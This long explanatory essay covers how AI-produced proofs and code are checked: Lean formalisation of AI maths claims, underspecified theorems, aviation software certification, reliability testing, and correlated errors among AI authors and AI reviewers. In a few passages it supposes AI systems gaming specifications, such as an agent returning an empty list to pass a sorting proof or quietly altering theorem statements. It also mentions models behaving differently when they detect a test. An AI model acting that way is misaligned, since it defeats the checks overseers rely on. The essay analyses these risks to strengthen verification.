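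Human confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own specialism. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42%. It quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model's attempts go wrong, which would help readers judge how far to trust an unformalised proof.

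### What the Lean check leaves to a reader

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to check what that statement means. A theorem about "primes" is about whatever numbers the file defines as prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file's definition of prime included every odd number, the formal version would be easy to prove, but the proof would not establish the conjecture. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

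Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add the conclusion as an extra axiom, and the file can still compile. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof merely because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. A person then needs to read only that short folder, and an agent can't change a theorem statement unnoticed while working on its proof.

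Even with the right theorem, the check may not cover the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the real value is 1. When they asked the model to write that argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

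They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, along with a Lean version. One step in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function (roughly, how sharply it can bend) by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding step in Lean uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion, so it doesn't establish the paper's bound. At another step, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

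None of this shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim there is one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the prize question may well be settled, but a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, but a careful person can still compare one paper with one file.

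De Millo and his co-authors would recognise some of what has happened since. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Checking the proof with a kernel can give him grounds for believing the theorem, but he still won't know why it is true. For a later claim, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, OpenAI has left its model's 1,147-page proof with five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before anyone else sees it.

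### Verified software written by AI

In software, the equivalent job is to write a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues named this "vericoding" and measured how well language models do it in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), with 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof, on 44% in Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, and on 27% in Lean. These results predate the models that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and today's rates are probably much higher, at least for problems the size of those in the benchmark.

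*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes an experiment in which AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan then had an AI agent test the program with random inputs. More than 100 million runs exposed no memory error in the verified code, but they did expose one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. They also exposed a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. Fifteen years earlier, Csmith had similarly found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert.

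Proofs are also starting to cover code that many people depend on. Lean's news page lists a July 2026 Microsoft Research report on verifying production code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. Cryptography suits this method unusually well because published standards specify exactly what the output should be. Most software has no such standard, and developers often use existing tests instead.

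### A sorting program that returns nothing

The zlib theorem also shows how much depends on the wording. Two programs that copy their input unchanged would satisfy it, because it requires that decompression return the original data but not that compression make the file smaller.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. The agent returns a program that ignores its input and outputs an empty list. This program meets the specification without sorting anything, because an empty list contains no number larger than the next. The proof takes one line, and any kernel will accept it.

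The obvious repairs don't go far enough.

1. Require the output to be as long as the input. A program that returns 0, 0, 0 passes.
2. Require also that every number in the output occurs in the input. For 3, 1, 2, a program can return 1, 1, 1.
3. Require also that every number in the input occurs in the output. For 3, 1, 3, a program can return 1, 1, 3, which has the right length and the right values but has swapped a 3 for a 1.

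The specification that works requires each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. A program could still satisfy it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion a second might need 77 years.

A human programmer given the first specification would almost certainly write a proper sorting program, because everybody knows what sorting is for. That shared understanding has always filled gaps in specifications. An AI agent usually has it too, but if its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted, returning an empty list is the easiest way to earn the reward. As agents get better at finding proofs, people need to read more carefully what was proved.

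A checked proof removes the need to trust its author. Whether it came from Leroy, a student or a model that was trying to cheat, the only remaining doubts are whether the specification is right and whether the trusted base is sound. This works very well for sorting, because the full specification fits in two sentences and millions of people can judge it. In the shop's case, a flawless proof that the routine returns p(1 + t) − v would still leave every voucher customer paying too much, because the specification itself is wrong.

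### Whether anyone can specify "aligned"

Engineers can prove some properties of trained neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues did so for small experimental networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network took a handful of numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within a stated range, the network never reports that the way is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could state this property formally because "straight ahead and approaching" describes a definite set of inputs.

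Alignment has nothing comparable, because what developers and users intend isn't available in a form a proof could use. Developers can't list every situation in advance, they disagree with each other, and they often discover what they want only after seeing a result they don't like. A formal definition of "aligned" would have to replace these intentions with something measurable, and the proof would then be about that substitute.

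In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way around the difficulty. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that others can check, either a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. For an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid, the world model would describe lines, loads and generators, and the specification might require voltages to stay within limits. The system could propose any plan, but only plans with a valid certificate would go ahead, so nobody would have to show that the system was aligned or understand how it worked internally.

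Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that formal verification can't deliver guarantees about the threats that worry people most. Proofs are about symbols, as Fetzer said, and they apply to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a model that predicts what a new molecule will do in every human body, or how a population will respond to a persuasive campaign. Nobody could collect all the measurements that such a model would need as a starting point. Dickson also doubted that AI would help with formal verification soon enough to matter. The events of 2026 have gone against him on the proving itself, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the missing biological knowledge.

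Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. A world model can be deliberately cautious, allowing for a range of outcomes where knowledge is incomplete, and they count weaker models and weaker forms of verification as steps towards the goal. That could work well for a grid, a chemical plant or a piece of encryption software. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, a model cautious enough to be true might allow so many outcomes that almost no reply could be certified. Developers would then want to narrow the model by adding assumptions, and each one would give a capable system another way to meet the formal requirements without doing what the developers intended, as in the empty list example.

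## Why flight software is certified by its process

Few programs have a specification complete enough to prove the program correct. Someone who wants to judge a finished program without trusting its producer can instead run it for a long time and count the failures. Aviation has unusually strict reliability targets, so its engineers worked out early how much confidence this kind of testing can justify.

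Bloomfield and Rushby explain that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the whole service life of an airliner type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about an hour and a half, which gives the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that even a system that just meets this target, one of many on each aircraft, has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

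### How long the testing would take

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). After a clean run, a tester can rule out any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which e^(−λt) = 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t.

If a program runs for t hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/t per hour. A thousand hours without a failure therefore can't rule out a rate of three failures per thousand hours. To lower the bound to one failure per billion hours, the program must run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. A single failure during the t hours would raise the bound to about 4.7/t.

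Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software can have a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out, because its inputs are random. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour, and any of them could be the first to trigger a mistake that was always there. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, the chance of failure per input has to be below about 3 in a million billion.

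They also asked whether fixing bugs during the test would shorten it. In six programs from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after five fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

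Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

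Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which can't wait a day between inputs.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about who built a program and how, but Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could never show that this knowledge justifies much confidence in software that must almost never fail. An experiment can compare two development methods on software that fails fairly often. Showing that a method produces software that fails once in a billion hours would take the same impossible amount of testing, repeated for many programs. They concluded that anyone choosing between methods for such software has to rely on extrapolation or on arguments that no experiment supports.

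Littlewood and Strigini treated the question as one of updating beliefs. An engineer starts with some opinion about the failure rate, and testing without failures makes her more confident that the rate is low. But if she can test for only a thousand hours, she can't conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure unless she more or less believed that before testing.

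A good track record is the natural basis for such a belief, but it provides less support than people expect. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that somebody knows those ten programs met the target.

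### Objectives in place of a number

Regulators responded by not requiring a failure rate for software. An early edition of the avionics standard explained that no available method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini summarized this position by writing that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage from the current edition, DO-178C, that takes the same position on predicting reliability.

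RTCA, an American standards body, published the flight software standard DO-178C in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to get software approved. DO-178C lists objectives for developers to meet, and the list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm. Some other industries instead expect developers to write a safety case for each system.

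| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers break the aircraft designers' requirements into detailed software requirements, and record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. The links run in both directions, so engineers can spot requirements that have no code and code that serves no requirement. In the shop example, these links would have exposed the unrequested log of card numbers.

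The last column of the table describes structural coverage. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests reached. An unreached part means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and either they are spinning or the pilot has pressed an override. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome.

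Independence here requires only that the person who verifies an item is not the person who developed it. Both can work for the same company and sit in the same office. The definition also allows a tool to do the verification instead of a person.

### When a tool needs qualifying

A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. Engineers must qualify a tool, meaning gather evidence that it is fit for the job, if they use it to skip or shorten a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If they verify the output in the usual way, they don't have to qualify the tool. Most projects never qualify their compiler because the tests run on the executable, so they check the compiler's output as well as the programmer's code.

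How much evidence a tool needs depends on the damage it could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so one used for Level A software needs roughly the same kind of evidence as the software itself. A testing or analysis tool can only miss an error, so it needs much less.

A team that uses an AI model to write Level A code doesn't need to qualify the model if people review the code against its requirements, trace it and test it as they would a colleague's. If the team wants to drop the review because the model performs well, it has to qualify the model at the highest level. The team would need detailed requirements for the model, a record of how its makers implemented them, and a fixed version. No general-purpose language model has requirements that can be traced to its weights, so a team can't currently qualify one.

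The principle allows any producer as long as the checking stays intact, but people will struggle to keep up with that checking when agents write code faster than they can read it. Developers may be tempted to have a second model review the code instead. Because a reviewer can miss errors but can't introduce them, the second model would face the lighter requirements. Those requirements make sense if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, but two copies of the same model may well misread a requirement in the same way.

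### What a process buys

Airliners have an excellent safety record, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it justifies the way engineers assure them. But the record reflects a whole system, including redundant hardware, cautious design and an obligation to report incidents promptly so that the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. It therefore doesn't show what is gained by meeting 71 objectives instead of 62.

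The main criticism of certifying software by its process is that there is little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the odds of success, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still couldn't agree on what compliance allows anyone to claim. Nobody was even collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

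They attributed part of the trouble to people wanting the wrong number from process evidence. Reviews, traceability and proofs are meant to remove faults or show that there aren't any. They are little help in estimating whether a program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion, but they can support a probability that it has no faults and so never fails. Littlewood and John Rushby developed the idea in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012).

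Let q be the probability that a program is free of dangerous faults. Then, after a clean test,

chance of failure ≈ (1 − q) × (chance that a faulty program passes the test and then fails).

Suppose the process evidence justifies q = 0.99, the program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and we want the probability that it will fail in the next 1,000. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours. Such a fault has a 37% chance of causing no failure during the test and then a 9.5% chance of causing one in the next 1,000 hours, so the chance of both is about 3.5%. Multiplying by 1 − q gives 0.035%. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, which uses only the failure-free test, gives 9%.

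Over a fleet's whole life, almost any fault would have time to appear, so the test adds little and the chance of failure could be close to 1 − q. But the official target for one system allows about a 10% chance of failure over the life of a large fleet. On this reckoning, developers would need about 90% confidence that the program has no dangerous faults, which is far easier to imagine achieving than three billion hours without a failure. They would also need testing to guard against an early failure.

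The same reasoning applies to a backup. Suppose a complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and a simple backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault. By Littlewood and Rushby's result, both fail together at most about once in a million demands.

A team still needs a basis for its value of q. By the track-record formula, it would need 98 earlier programs, all known to be fault-free, to justify a value of 99%. The reply explains why process evidence matters and which records the industry should keep, but the industry hasn't kept those records.

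### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. On each flight, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crew lost control. MCAS did what its specification called for, and the official reviews did not trace the crashes to a coding error. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, in which parts that work as specified combine to cause an accident.

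The specification let MCAS act on the reading from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, reported in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it quickly, so it rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots in those tests therefore faced an easier problem than the accident crews did. According to the 2020 report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing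 test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, compared with the four seconds that federal guidance assumed, and had called the result catastrophic.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The international panel found signs that some of these employees had come under undue pressure, and that FAA staff didn't know enough about MCAS. The panel thought the FAA staff would probably have raised a formal query about MCAS if they had known the details.

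The MCAS case counts against relying on process, though not because engineers ignored DO-178C. The standard starts from requirements and a severity rating that somebody else has supplied, so engineers can trace, review and test every line against a requirement that should never have existed. A severity rating that is too low also reduces the amount of checking. The probability q has the same weakness if people count faults only against the specification, since MCAS could then have scored close to 1.

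### Aviation rules for AI in 2026

Machine learning fits DO-178C badly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that regulators have to assess the training data as well as the software, because nobody programs the model's decisions explicitly. Developers therefore can't trace a detailed requirement to a line of code. Structural coverage is also no longer a useful measure, because one input can run every line of the short program that does a neural network's arithmetic.

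The main attempt at a replacement is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. The committee writing it was formed in 2019. In August 2025, while a draft was out for public comment, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) listed June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page on the committee's work, *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026.

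EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released draft technical guidance that also covers what it calls advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 and is still developing its guidance.

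These documents cover trained models that perform aviation tasks. DO-178C and DO-330 still apply to ordinary flight software that a language model helped to write. Some of the process evidence that regulators read may soon be AI-generated too, since one finalist in a competition EASA held in September was an AI system that helps engineers with certification and compliance.

### Ten thousand clean runs

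The 3/t bound applies to separate uses as well as to hours. If a developer runs an AI model through 10,000 test tasks and sees no dangerous behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that upper bound, the model would fail about 300 times in a million uses, and a popular model can reach a million uses very quickly.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because their tests can resemble Butler and Finelli's exception. They can run thousands of copies of a model on test tasks at once, without waiting for real time to pass. If the tasks are short, it may be feasible to complete three million runs without a failure, which is enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million. A bound of one in a billion would require three billion such runs.

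With that much computing power, the number of test runs is no longer the main worry. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheaper computers had made huge simulated tests possible, and that doubts had then shifted to the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each run passed. If the oracle catches only half of the dangerous runs, 10,000 clean results allow for up to 600 failures in a million, instead of the 300 that a perfect oracle would allow.

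The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Users will do things that testers didn't think of, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Test results from an earlier version of the model don't count towards a new one unless the developer can show that the changes did no harm.

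Developers can hardly use the other route, through q, for the model itself, because it requires a good chance that the system has no dangerous faults, and nobody could claim that for a general-purpose assistant. The route looks more promising for conventional code written by an AI, if developers record how often code made in the same way later turned out to be faulty.

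## The Knight–Leveson experiment on independent checkers

If nobody can test one program long enough to show that it almost never fails, engineers might do better by combining several less reliable ones. In multi-version (or N-version) programming, separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the answer most of them give.

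Suppose three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same input, which happens on about three inputs in a million. By the 3/t bound, testers could establish each version's failure rate with 3,000 clean runs of that version, but they would need a million clean runs to establish the majority's failure rate directly.

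By the mid-1980s some engineers were relying on this idea. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Some researchers proposed using a second version as the test oracle. Testers could then run huge numbers of inputs and count an output as right whenever both versions produced it. This method cannot find a mistake that both versions share.

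### Twenty-seven versions of one program

All of this depended on independence, which nobody had tested rigorously before *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, with nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each writing one version. The program reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

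The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

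Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

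Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was 0°, but forgot that it is 180° when that point lies between the other two. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

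About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. A shared education doesn't explain these common faults well, because they turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing may catch the slips peculiar to one programmer but leave the misconceptions many share. If so, ordinary checking makes the remaining errors more correlated.

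### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of multi-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Avizienis blamed the faults on a "casual programming process" and thought a rigorous one would have removed most of them. The UCLA group had written six versions of a flight-control program and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

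Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs, and that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the versions failed independently. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, which harms a voting system as much as identical faults do. Knight and Leveson's specification was only six pages long because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmers, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed much of the design. The critics had thought the shorter specification left too little room for diversity.

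Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A NASA-led group that included Kelly wrote 20 programs at four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, using methods close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Nobody had shown that a stricter process would remove shared mistakes, though it might reduce them.

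Joseph objected that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the majority agrees on the same wrong output, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. The objection deserved a fuller answer, because which side is right depends on what happens after the system stops. A train can wait at a red light, but an aircraft may have no safe way to wait during landing.

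Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. Their result applied to one small program, and they didn't say that multi-version programming never works. They advised against relying on it where lives were at stake if the reliability calculation assumed that the versions failed independently.

### Why separate work fails together

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a version picked at random from all those programmers might write will fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the expected failure rate of a single version.

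Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on a given input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more likely.

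Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. If all the failures instead fall on the same 2% of inputs, where each version fails half the time, both fail on 0.5% of inputs (2% × ½ × ½), fifty times the independent figure. When the first version fails, the second then has a 50% chance of failing too, compared with 1% under independence.

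Adding a third version and taking a majority vote wouldn't help in this example. On a hard input, two or more of the three versions fail half the time, so the voting system fails on 1% of inputs, the same as a single version. If the same failures were spread over 10% of inputs, with each version failing on a tenth of those, voting would cut the failure rate to 0.28%. On inputs where more than half of all versions would fail, voting raises the failure rate.

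A reviewer fits the same model. A mistake gets through if the author makes it and the reviewer misses it, so

chance of a missed mistake = chance that the author errs × chance that the reviewer misses *that* error.

A reviewer that catches 90% of errors overall may catch far fewer of those the author tends to make.

### The same program, written by AI agents

AI has made extra versions easy to produce, so researchers can repeat these experiments without recruiting a class of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

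| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs with joint failures, expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average, but voting improved them only threefold, compared with about eighteenfold for the students' programs. The main cause was a geometric shortcut that many agents took. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The published figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 versions failing together on the same 419 inputs. Switching the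 programming language or the agent system often did not prevent this mistake.

Voting removed errors that only one version made. One version failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average number of failures per version, but no group of three voting versions failed more than 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 contest-style problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if failures were independent. When one model wrote all five versions, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge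 cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

However, groups of five versions from one model were fully correct 94% of the time, more often than groups of five from a mixture of models, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the same-model groups. A developer who swaps a good model for a weaker one to gain diversity may get a less reliable system.

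### Models that agree on wrong answers

An AI reviewer usually judges an existing answer rather than writing a rival program, so it may accept the author's mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

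Part of this excess arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The random figure is therefore a poor prediction of how two unrelated models would behave. The agreement is no less dangerous, though, because plausible wrong answers are the ones a second model needs to reject.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

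Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the other models' answers. The judges scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, especially models from the judge's own company, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so simple agreement exaggerates how alike good models are. Their measure is

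similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of 0 means no more agreement than that. They calculate agreement from the probabilities that each model gives to every option, so the measure also counts a shared wrong answer as agreement and two different wrong answers as disagreement.

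Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Qwen model got 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't show what causes the similarity.

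The same trend may not hold for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of the stronger models in their set were more distinctive. However, they recorded which tests a program failed, whereas Kim and Goel and their colleagues looked at which wrong option a model chose. Also, only a few of the twelve coding models were strong. Nobody has settled the question for the most capable models of 2026.

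### Reviewing a sibling's code

A judge might also favour its own work because it recognises that work as its own. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this with GPT-5 and four mostly smaller models. When the models were shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them tended to claim the longer solution when they were shown two.

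Only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own solutions when it judged quality without knowing who wrote them. The preference disappeared after Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations and renamed local variables. Developers could easily do the same before an AI review, but this would only remove a preference for a style, and any shared misreading of a requirement would remain. A program trained to identify authors could still tell most of the cleaned-up solutions apart, so a model with similar training might too.

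*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

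This evidence is weak. It comes from a single-author preprint, and the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. Song also excluded one run because its findings might not have been genuine model output. The planted errors may also differ from the ones Claude would make. A fairer test would use real mistakes by the author model and count how many each reviewer missed.

### Finding a checker with different weaknesses

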